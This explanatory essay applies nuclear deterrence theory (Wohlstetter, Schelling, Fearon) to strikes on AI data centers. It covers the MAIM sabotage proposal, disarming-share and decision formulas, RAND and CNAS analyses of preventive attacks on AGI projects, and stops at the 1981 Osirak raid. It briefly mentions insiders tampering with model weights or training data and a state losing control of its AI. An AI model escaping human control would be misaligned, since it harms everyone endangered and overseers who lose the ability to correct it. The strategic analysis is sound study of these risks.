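# Whether striking a rival's AI compute disarms its ability to retaliate

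## Nuclear first strikes, AI data centers and the proposal to deter by sabotage

AI compute is the specialized chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house and power them. It now costs so much, and matters so much to national power, that strategists treat it as a target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed that rival powers deter one another from reckless bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them, with bombing data centers as a last resort. The proposal is modeled on nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

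If one power destroyed its rival's largest training clusters overnight, the rival would lose equipment worth tens of billions of dollars and, perhaps for years, its best means of building a new model. The next morning it would still have its missile submarines, land-based missiles and hackers. Cold War strategists worried most about an attack that would eliminate such retaliatory forces. How much of their reasoning applies to AI depends on whether losing compute would eliminate any of these forces or weaken them enough to matter.

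### The fear of a disarming strike

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is the opening attack and a second strike is the victim's reply. A disarming strike is a first strike that aims to destroy the victim's retaliatory force, which is anything the victim could use to hurt the attacker afterwards. In the 1950s that force consisted of missiles and bombers, and it now includes drones and cyber units too.

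Many Western writers of the 1950s assumed that two nuclear powers would deter each other simply by owning the bomb. The best-known dissent came from Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defense think tank. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argued that counting each side's weapons was of very little use to a planner, because a victim can retaliate only with the weapons that survive. A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack on that scale, even if all ten were kept in very strong shelters at separate places. Costs also favored the attacker, since a squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years and a missile that could eliminate it cost perhaps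 sixteen million.

The real American force had the same weakness in a milder form. Its bombers were in the air about four percent of the time. In RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and his colleague Hoffman calculated in 1954 that a surprise attack with three or four missiles per base would on average destroy more than 80 percent of the bombers on the ground at the most distant bases, and that two missiles per base would destroy about 90 percent at closer ones. A strike's disarming share, *d*, is the fraction of the victim's retaliatory power that it removes. If those bombers had been the United States' only means of retaliation, *d* would have been between 0.8 and 0.9.

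Wohlstetter compared a world in which either side could disarm the other by striking first to a Western gun duel. Whoever shoots first may walk away unhurt, and whoever waits probably dies, so even a side that wants no war has a reason to start one. Strategists later called the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by striking first when war looks likely, crisis stability. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces the theory to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 of a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Acton limits the term to nuclear use driven by fear that the other side is about to use nuclear weapons. He also warns against judging stability by weapons alone, since bad advice, emotion and misperception can push leaders to strike even when the balance of forces favors waiting. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, from CISSM at the University of Maryland,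 uses a broader definition that covers any incentive to pre-empt or escalate. The broader definition suits attacks on data centers better, because the first strike would probably not be nuclear.

The solution to the gun duel is a second-strike capability, meaning retaliatory forces so sure to survive that any first strike would bring unacceptable punishment. Mobility is one way to get it because, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for Joint Nuclear Operations* (1995), an attacker cannot be certain of destroying a weapon whose position it cannot predict. But survival is only one of the six requirements Wohlstetter listed. A retaliatory force must also operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive a decision to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy its target in spite of shelters. Wohlstetter pointed out that an enemy might block the order to fire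 by jamming long-distance communications or destroying the centers that send it. A strike on computers could therefore disarm a country without hitting any missiles, if the country's forces could not aim or fire without those computers.

Planners also sort attacks by what they hit. Counterforce targeting goes after the enemy's weapons and the means of commanding them. The Joint Chiefs listed bomber bases, submarine bases, missile silos and command centers. Countervalue targeting goes after what the enemy values, which the Joint Chiefs defined as the industries, resources and institutions that help it wage war, though popular accounts usually take the term to mean cities. The Joint Chiefs noted that these targets tend to be softer and less protected. Acton (2023), in *Two Myths about Counterforce*, treats war-supporting industry as separate from both nuclear forces and population, and reports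 that a 2009 American war plan still had a heading for it. A commercial data center fits most easily in that category, alongside refineries and steel mills, but one running the software a general staff uses to pick targets would be harder to classify.

### What an AI campus is, and why it makes an easy target

Developers train a model by running one enormous calculation, often for months, on a training cluster, a group of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. It consists of many separate jobs, so it can run at many sites and on much smaller groups of chips. Losing a training cluster therefore delays the next model but does not stop an existing one if copies of its weights are on working machines elsewhere.

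Training models and serving users look much the same from the outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts any set of neighboring buildings with AI chips and a common owner or operator as one AI data center, whichever use the chips are put to. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a whole site does not necessarily work on a single training run. Operators can divide it among customers and run many jobs at once.

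Epoch AI estimated in late November 2026 that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, could draw 1,246 megawatts. The figure was 1,037 megawatts for the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, and 824 for the Oracle campus at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. The five largest sites together hold about 28 percent of the capacity at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that the database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 percent. If power is a fair guide to computing capacity, the top five hold roughly an eighth of the world total. An attacker who destroyed all five would still leave most of the world's AI chips running.

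Nobody can move such a campus out of the way in a crisis. Developers choose places with cheap power and good network connections, which they can do because, as Understanding AI notes, AI work does not need to sit close to its users. Building there costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power by Epoch AI's estimate, two thirds of it for servers and networking. A crisis lasts days or weeks, so the owner could not replace a campus lost at the start until long after the crisis ended. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power.

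AI data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's staff find campuses with commercial satellite images, building permits and news reports. They look for a combination of cooling units around the buildings or on the roofs, rows of diesel generators, and an electrical substation. An intelligence service can presumably do better. Epoch's method often misses sites under 100 megawatts, some standard Amazon buildings show no cooling fans from above, and the tenant's identity is often secret. An attacker can thus find the building much more easily than it can learn what the chips inside are doing.

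Guards and fences protect data centers from intruders but not from drones or missiles, as Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) observed after Iran hit several in the Gulf. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burial would help, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and a project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An attacker can also leave the buildings alone and cut their local power, water and data lines, which Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College list as targets in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. They also note that most American and Chinese data centers lie deep inside national borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

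An AI campus is therefore vulnerable in much the same way as one of Wohlstetter's bomber bases. It is very valuable, sits at a fixed and known location, and has little protection. But the bombers mattered to Wohlstetter because the United States would have used them to retaliate, and a data center may or may not have a role in retaliation.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). It is meant to deter any state from seeking a monopoly on the most advanced AI, above all on superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think rivals would fear that the state might use the AI to invent weapons that upset the nuclear balance, for instance by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or might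 lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Any rival that judged the risk unacceptable would therefore disable the project before it was complete, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start. They think the AI powers are already in this situation, whether or not governments have noticed.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps. The first is espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. The third is open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. The fourth is physical attacks on data centers, which they think would probably be unnecessary, and the last is broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. To keep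 escalation from leading to war, they want states to make these steps known in advance, build large data centers far from cities, and accept inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centers. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

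Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before a rival's project succeeds, when the rival may have attacked nobody. Such sabotage is a denial strike, which aims to keep a rival from gaining a capability, whether or not the rival can hit back. It is also preventive, because it forestalls a future shift in power; a pre-emptive strike forestalls an attack that the striker believes is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an example from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. China had no bomb until 1964, so a raid before then would have aimed to prevent an arsenal rather than destroy one.

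Nuclear retaliation works only if the victim's weapons survive the first strike, whereas MAIM depends on sabotage stopping the rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "does not displace MAD", so a state that loses its data centers may still have a full nuclear arsenal. Critics have raised other doubts about MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, objects that the threat deters only leaders who already believe in it.

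Most of the difficulty lies in the treaty comparison. Under mutual assured destruction, leaving cities exposed to attack was supposed to keep the peace, while leaving weapons exposed threatened it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centers like cities by asking states to leave them open to attack. But data centers may be more like weapons, in which case exposing them would threaten the peace.

### Retaliatory asset or prize

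If armed forces come to use models running in a few large data centers to find targets, steer drones and break into networks, a strike on those data centers would remove part of the victim's ability to retaliate. *d* would then rise well above zero. The vulnerability of both sides' data centers would itself be a danger, because in a crisis each side would have some version of the gunfighter's reason to fire first.

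States may instead want compute for the wealth and future weapons it could bring. Destroying it could deprive the victim of a fortune and years of progress while *d* stayed close to zero. The victim would still have all its existing weapons, and a new reason to use some of them. A rival might still attack to deny the victim those future gains, but it could not expect the attack to spare it from retaliation.

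Whether a strike weakens retaliation may depend on what the data center is being used for. Destroying a site partway through a training run would not weaken an immediate counterattack, but destroying one that runs models a cyber command already uses might weaken it considerably.

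## How a disarming first strike creates pressure to shoot first

The gun duel that Wohlstetter described becomes more dangerous once each side considers the other's fear of being attacked. A government whose bombers sit exposed on the ground can avoid losing them by launching them at the first sign of an attack, or by attacking first. Its rival can work this out too, which gives the rival another reason to strike first.

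In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both preferred peace could go to war because their fears of being attacked built on each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a 1960 book that includes the paper, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both people would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar has a reason to shoot if the burglar thinks the householder is about to shoot, or thinks the householder expects to be shot at.

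### When waiting becomes the worse bet

In Schelling's simplest model, peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war in which both attack at once is worth 0. A side that catches its rival unprepared gets *h*, and the rival gets −*h*. Each side has some probability, *P*, of attacking when it should not, through accident, irrationality or misjudgment, and both sides know these probabilities. If the rival otherwise intends to wait, a side does better to wait too as long as the rival's *P* is below 1 − *h*.

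Suppose *h* is 0.5 and each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking when it should not. If both decide to wait, waiting is worth 0.64 to each of them, while attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. If the chance is 0.8 instead, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack, even though both would prefer peace.

The value of *h* depends largely on how far a surprise attack disarms the victim. If the attack would destroy nearly all of the victim's retaliatory force, *h* might be 0.9, and a government would do better to strike first once it thought the chance of being attacked was above 10 percent. If the attack would destroy almost none of that force, firing first would start much the same war as both sides firing at once. *h* would then be close to zero, and striking first would make sense only if a government were almost certain that an attack was coming. A strike on data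 centers might also benefit the attacker in another way, for instance by delaying the rival's next model, so *h* could be above zero even if the strike disarmed nobody.

In the model, both sides attack if either probability is above the limit. If both are below it, neither attacks, because each side can see that the other has no reason to strike, and further rounds of "he thinks I think" don't change that. The outcome is, in Schelling's words, "either joint attack or no attack", rather than the gradual spiral that the burglar story suggests.

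To get a spiral, Schelling had to add something that changes gradually as fear grows. One candidate is nervousness, because each person's trembling frightens the other. Another, which can trap even calm and rational governments, is a warning system that makes mistakes. It can miss an incoming bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to "retaliate" against a false alarm, which puts its rival in more danger, so the rival starts acting on weaker evidence too.

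Both sides end up worse off than if they had kept their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling compares them to two armed watchmen in the same building, who would be safer if both agreed to be a little slower to shoot. But such an agreement is hard to enforce, because much of a warning system's sensitivity lies in instructions about how long to wait and how much risk to accept, which a rival cannot see. Changing the weapons is easier. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 magazine article, Schelling called for forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning. Such forces would need to survive an attack.

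### How submarines and silos break the chain

A missile submarine removes the pressure to shoot first, because its owner does not need to fire early to avoid losing it. Schelling wrote that an undetectable and reliable submarine would have the advantage of "not needing to strike first in order to strike at all". He wanted the Soviet Union to have such submarines too, because a Soviet government that felt safe from an American first strike would have less reason to attempt its own. He thought the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, but that Americans should perhaps hope it would fail.

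A silo stays in one place, which the enemy probably knows, but it protects a missile by forcing an attacker to use more weapons to destroy it. Schelling worked through a case in which each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate adequately. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire just over 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400, and more than 2,400 at a force of 800. A larger force can therefore be more stabilizing than a smaller one. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND study, reached a related conclusion by comparing how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. It found that merely cutting the two superpowers' arsenals would do little for stability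 and might reduce it, because the type of weapon and the way it was based mattered more than the number.

More accurate warheads have since made silos less protective. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies a model by the scholar Wu Riqiang to an American nuclear strike on China. It finds that China should not currently expect any of its silos to survive, and that only two or three silo-based missiles would survive in 2035 even if China had loaded all its new silos. China's submarines are also much noisier than American or Russian ones. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. China could respond by preparing to launch its missiles before incoming warheads hit them. That would protect the missiles but bring back the danger of launching on a false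 alarm.

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker has to succeed against every kind of weapon at once. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, it must stop the victim from launching on warning, find and sink its submarines within minutes, and destroy any mobile launchers that have dispersed. Success against one kind of weapon may achieve little. When Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and attacked its bomber bases in 2025, it may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's flyable strategic bombers, according to estimates cited by CSIS. But Russia also had missiles on land and at sea, and *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) notes that experts still see no imminent collapse in its ability to inflict a deterring second strike.

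### Measuring how far a strike on compute disarms

The Russian case shows why an estimate of the disarming share, *d*, has to weigh each force by how much of the total retaliation it could deliver. A strike on AI compute adds a complication, since it weakens a force only as far as that force depends on the computers. For such a strike, *d* is the sum of one product for each of the victim's forces:

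*d* = Σ (*w*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is force *i*'s share of all the retaliatory damage the victim could do, so the *w*s add up to 1. The second factor, *e*ᵢ, is the fraction of the force's effect that would disappear if it lost all the compute it relies on. The third, *c*ᵢ, is the fraction of that compute that the strike destroys and the victim cannot replace during the crisis.

The last factor, *c*, concerns only the computers the force uses. An army that runs its targeting software on machines at its own bases has a *c* near zero even if every commercial campus in the country is destroyed. An army that rents space at a bombed campus also has a low *c* if it can move the work to another site within hours.

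The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real country.

| Force | *w* | *e* | *c* | Contribution to *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.60 | 0 | any value | 0 |
| Conventional | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Cyber | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.045 |

In this example, the nuclear forces lose nothing because they do not use AI compute. Conventional forces would lose a fifth of their effect without it, but the strike destroys only 30 percent of the compute they use. The hackers depend on compute more heavily and add twice as much to *d* as the conventional forces do, despite their smaller weight. Altogether, the victim loses 4.5 percent of its power to retaliate, a *d* of 0.045. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of the same country's nuclear force would give a *d* of 0.54, twelve times as high, before counting any aircraft or cyber units lost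 in the same attack.

Further bombing would not close the gap. If the attacker destroyed every computer these forces use, *d* would rise only to 0.125, because most of the victim's retaliatory power does not depend on the computers. A change in how the nuclear forces work would matter more. If they came to rely on AI compute for a fifth of their effect, and a strike destroyed half of that compute, they alone would add 0.06 to *d*, more than the conventional and cyber forces combined. The result therefore depends most on *e* for nuclear weapons.

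A second assumption matters almost as much. The attacker may believe that its victim would never use nuclear weapons in response to the loss of data centers. If it therefore leaves them out of the calculation, the conventional and cyber weights must add up to 1, so they become 0.625 and 0.375, and *d* rises to about 0.11. The victim still keeps almost nine tenths of the retaliatory capability that the attacker takes seriously.

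But *d* leaves out most of what has changed in that case. Before the strike, the attacker's disbelief has already lowered the punishment it expects from 1 to 0.4, and the strike lowers it only to about 0.36. The attacker's confidence would come mainly from its judgment of the victim's resolve and hardly at all from the damage it had done.

The formula also simplifies how forces work by assuming that losing half the compute removes half of the effect that depends on it. In practice, commanders would give the remaining chips to the most urgent jobs, so the first losses might reduce that effect only slightly. Losing one indispensable system could reduce it by far more than that system's share of the chips. The formula also doesn't account for forces that depend on one another, as when hackers disable a radar so that aircraft can get through.

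### What the attacker can bear, and what each side believes

Deterrence depends on the retaliation that would remain after a strike, so it can fail when *d* is low and hold when *d* is high. Schelling observed that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving. The attacker faces about 200 bombers either way, although *d* is 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. In the CSIS calculations, an American strike in the 2030s on Chinese mobile missiles already on high alert would leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads, which could still devastate American cities.

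Small surviving forces are dangerous because the attacker may hope to stop them. Advocates of better American missile defenses think future systems should be able to intercept an attack of about that size. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defenses against the other superpower's missiles would generally erode stability. A defense that could not stop a full attack might stop the force that survived a first strike, so even a modest rise in *d* could matter if it made the surviving force small enough to stop.

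*Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) sets out the argument that a first-strike advantage can be destabilizing even when retaliation would do terrible damage, because leaders who think war is likely enough may see striking first as the least of evils. The paper also identifies conditions under which a crisis stays stable despite such an advantage. Still, a *d* of 0.045 could in principle tempt a government that had already given up on avoiding war, if striking first did not leave it worse off in any other way.

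All of these judgments depend on what each side believes *d* to be, and governments can disagree widely about *d* even after an attack. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and Israel spent weeks trying to destroy the missile force that Iran was using to retaliate. Cancian and Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, cite an Israeli report that 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* put the loss at roughly 75 percent. Yet Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*, reported that in late March American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, and that another third was probably damaged or buried.

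Estimates of how much of Iran's missile force survived did not converge quickly. In April, *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (Kogan, 2026) reported an American assessment that counted launchers under the rubble as surviving. In May, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the *New York Times* reported that Iran had kept about 70 percent of its prewar missiles, while FDD itself thought Iran might have lost between a third and a half. By November, American officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, about half the prewar total, and said that it was rebuilding its stocks, according to *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (i24NEWS, 2026).

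The disagreement was partly about what to count. A missile without a launcher can't be used today but may be usable next month. Iran's rate of fire was also a poor guide to how many weapons it had left. A Pentagon official told Stewart and colleagues that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90 percent, but Cancian and Park point out that Iran may have been rationing its weapons, and the few it did fire still damaged energy facilities.

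Estimating *d* would probably be harder for a strike on compute, because the attacker would have to know which military units were using the chips and how well those units could operate without them. If the attacker overestimates its rival's dependence on the chips, it may strike in the false hope of escaping retaliation. The rival may also overestimate its own dependence and fire early to avoid a loss that would hardly have weakened it.

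## Why a state might strike compute without expecting to disarm its rival

A government might bomb its rival's data centers, even if it were certain that all the rival's missiles would survive, because it feared how powerful the rival would be in five years more than anything the rival could do now. A war started for this reason is called a preventive war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice than the fear of an imminent attack.

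### The promise a rising power cannot make

James Fearon, an American political scientist, argues that because both sides lose lives and money in a war, there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. A declining state's reason to attack is therefore not enough to explain a preventive war. The explanation must also show why the rising state, which does not want a war while it is still weak, can't offer its rival enough to keep the peace.

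Fearon's answer is a commitment problem. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but nobody can force it to keep them once it has grown stronger. Both sides know it will then be able to demand more, so the declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

Suppose two states in Fearon's model divide a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at 90 percent of this year's, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10 today. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 40 percent chance from next year on. War would lower its payoff by 2, and the winner would keep the prize.

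Fighting now is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to the declining state. Fighting next year would be worth only 4 − 2 = 2, so the rising state won't need to offer it more than 2 then. This year the rising state can offer at most the entire prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state, less than the 5 it gets from fighting now, so it attacks.

Both states would do better with a permanent split of 60 percent for the declining state and 40 percent for the rising state. The declining state would get 6 instead of 5, and the rising state would get 4, compared with less than 3 from war. But the rising state would have a strong incentive to break the agreement next year.

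In Fearon's general version, the declining state attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's share relative to this year's. In the example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.02. The formula applies as long as the declining state would rather fight next year than give up everything. If its cost of war were too high for that, the comparison would change, but in this example it would still attack now unless that cost exceeded 6, or over half of everything at stake.

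The two states in the model agree on who is stronger and understand each other's aims, and neither has to be aggressive. The declining state can have a reason to strike even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled most of the region's oil, it could have driven a much harder bargain. In the same way, a country falling behind in AI might fear losing one dispute after another over trade or territory to a rival that never attacked it.

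Fearon also sees the problem in the crisis of 1914. German leaders worried about Russia's growing army, partly because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but no one could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were often expected to let their rivals gain some too. A country leading in AI could similarly limit its own compute or share its models. But compute, like territory, is a source of power, so a state that gives it up has less to bargain with next time. According to Fearon, Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because the Finns expected him to use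 the islands to press for more.

Such bargains should be easier when the two sides can trade power in small amounts. Being able to limit data centers a few megawatts at a time helps, unless reaching some level of AI ability brings a sudden jump in a state's power. Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon describes, including those behind preventive and pre-emptive attacks, share one basic mechanism: a large, rapid shift in the balance of power.

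In Fearon's account of pre-emption, no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured on the same scale. Smaller advantages narrow the range of settlements that can hold. When the disarming share, *d*, is low, a strike on compute barely weakens the victim's forces and adds little to the advantage of striking first. But the strike could still prevent the later shift in power, so the commitment problem remains.

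Secrecy can make it harder to correct a rival's misjudgment. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining its plans, because that would have spoiled the plans. An AI developer has a similar difficulty if the best proof of its progress would help a rival copy or sabotage its work. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the greater danger.

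### Weighing the delay against the retaliation

A government considering a strike has to compare the harm it hopes to prevent with the harm it expects to suffer. A simple rule is to strike when

*q* × *a* × *L* > *C* × (1 − *d*) + *K*

*L* is the loss the striker fears if the rival's project goes ahead, *q* is the chance that the strike works, and *a* is the share of *L* that the resulting delay would avert. *C* is the harm that full retaliation would do to the striker, and *d* is the fraction by which the strike reduces that harm. *K* covers all other harm to the striker, such as lost aircraft, sanctions and the anger of allies.

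Suppose that *q* is 0.6, *a* is 0.5, *C* is 40, *K* is 5, and the strike does not disarm the victim, so *d* is 0. If *L* is 100, the striker expects to gain 30 and lose 45, so it holds back. If *L* is 200, it expects to gain 60 and still lose 45, so it attacks. It breaks even when *L* is 150. When *d* is 0, the striker cannot hope to escape retaliation by attacking, but it may still attack to prevent a future loss.

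The table changes one number at a time to show how much each matters.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of striking | *L* needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 150 |
| *d* rises to 0.045 | 43.2 | 144 |
| *d* rises to 0.9 | 9 | 30 |
| *q* falls to 0.3 | 45 | 300 |
| *a* falls to 0.25 | 45 | 300 |
| Striker expects only a quarter of full retaliation | 15 | 50 |
| *C* rises to 1,000 | 1,005 | 3,350 |

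Destroying 4.5 percent of the victim's retaliatory force (*d* = 0.045), as in the previous section's imaginary country, hardly affects the decision to strike. Destroying 90 percent would affect it greatly, which is why Wohlstetter worried about bombers on the ground. But the striker's guess about the victim's resolve can matter almost as much. Expecting the victim to hold back three quarters of its retaliation affects the calculation as much as destroying three quarters of its forces.

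In the last row, by contrast, the striker expects a large nuclear response, and even a very great fear about the future may not justify an attack. The striker would have to fear a loss more than three times as bad as the retaliation, because the strike might fail and would avert only part of the loss even if it worked.

For a strike on compute, *a* may be the hardest number to estimate. Delay helps the striker mainly if it can use the time to catch up, strengthen its defenses or negotiate. Replacing a large campus could take years, but a victim with chips elsewhere could restart its project much sooner. A strike after a training run had finished might achieve almost nothing if the developer had already copied the weights to another site.

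The rule also compares a strike only with doing nothing, but governments have other options. Suppose covert sabotage has a 0.3 chance of working, would avert 0.3 of the loss if it worked, and has total expected costs of 7. At an *L* of 100, sabotage is worth 9 − 7 = 2, while bombing is worth 30 − 45 = −15. Bombing is better than doing nothing once *L* exceeds 150, but better than sabotage only once *L* exceeds about 181. Between those values, a government that could use sabotage would have reason not to bomb, even if it thought bombing was better than doing nothing.

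### Who would be most likely to strike

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how these pressures might apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They set out a framework of variables that make preventive war more or less likely, then use three scenarios to consider how the pressure to act might lead to war. They conclude that war is improbable in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

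RAND's final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion but compares the likelihood of preventive *attacks*, whereas the working paper compared the likelihood of preventive *wars*. The new wording is broader because a raid on a data center could be an attack without leading to a war. Both versions describe war as improbable, but neither abstract makes the same claim about a limited attack.

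The decision rule suggests one possible reason for this ranking, even though a state about to fall behind would appear to have the most to fear. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act before the rival's AGI exists, when it can only guess how large *L* is and whether the project will succeed. A state that already has AGI would know more about what the technology can do. It might also have used AGI to improve its defenses, and so expect less retaliation.

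This puts Burdette and Demelash at odds with Hendrycks and colleagues, whose scheme depends on trailing states being ready to sabotage the leader. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because most of the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind would fall well short of war. But if states are reluctant to use force against a leading project, the last steps of the MAIM escalation ladder are less credible than the first.

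Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can do. In his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes RAND's work to mean that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He describes this as a trap for anyone who advises governments. Telling officials how much AI could change the world may help them prepare, but it may also make them expect to lose more by coming second.

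At least one prominent analyst has asked the US government to prepare for that situation. Jacob Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that published his *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27, 2026. The paper's summary recommends that officials rehearse a scenario in which they must decide when and how to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

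The press concentrated on the most extreme option. According to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), Stokes wants the government to consider strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before the system exists. Agencies would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but also that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The decision rule requires this same comparison between bombing and sabotage.

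A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Other parts of Stokes's analysis also weaken the case for a strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. That would make *L* smaller or less certain. Stokes also notes that AGI might arrive gradually and without anyone outside noticing, in which case a government would not know when to strike.

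Critics focused on the risks of such strikes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told The Star that they would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and that hitting data centers for what they might do would be extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, threatened missile strikes on the American mainland in response, according to *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」* on the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but his threat is plausible in one respect, since bombing a data center would not stop those missiles.

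### Osirak, 1981

Israel carried out this kind of strike against a nuclear program on June 7, 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Menachem Begin's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the raid did not hit its army, air force or missiles, so *d* was zero.

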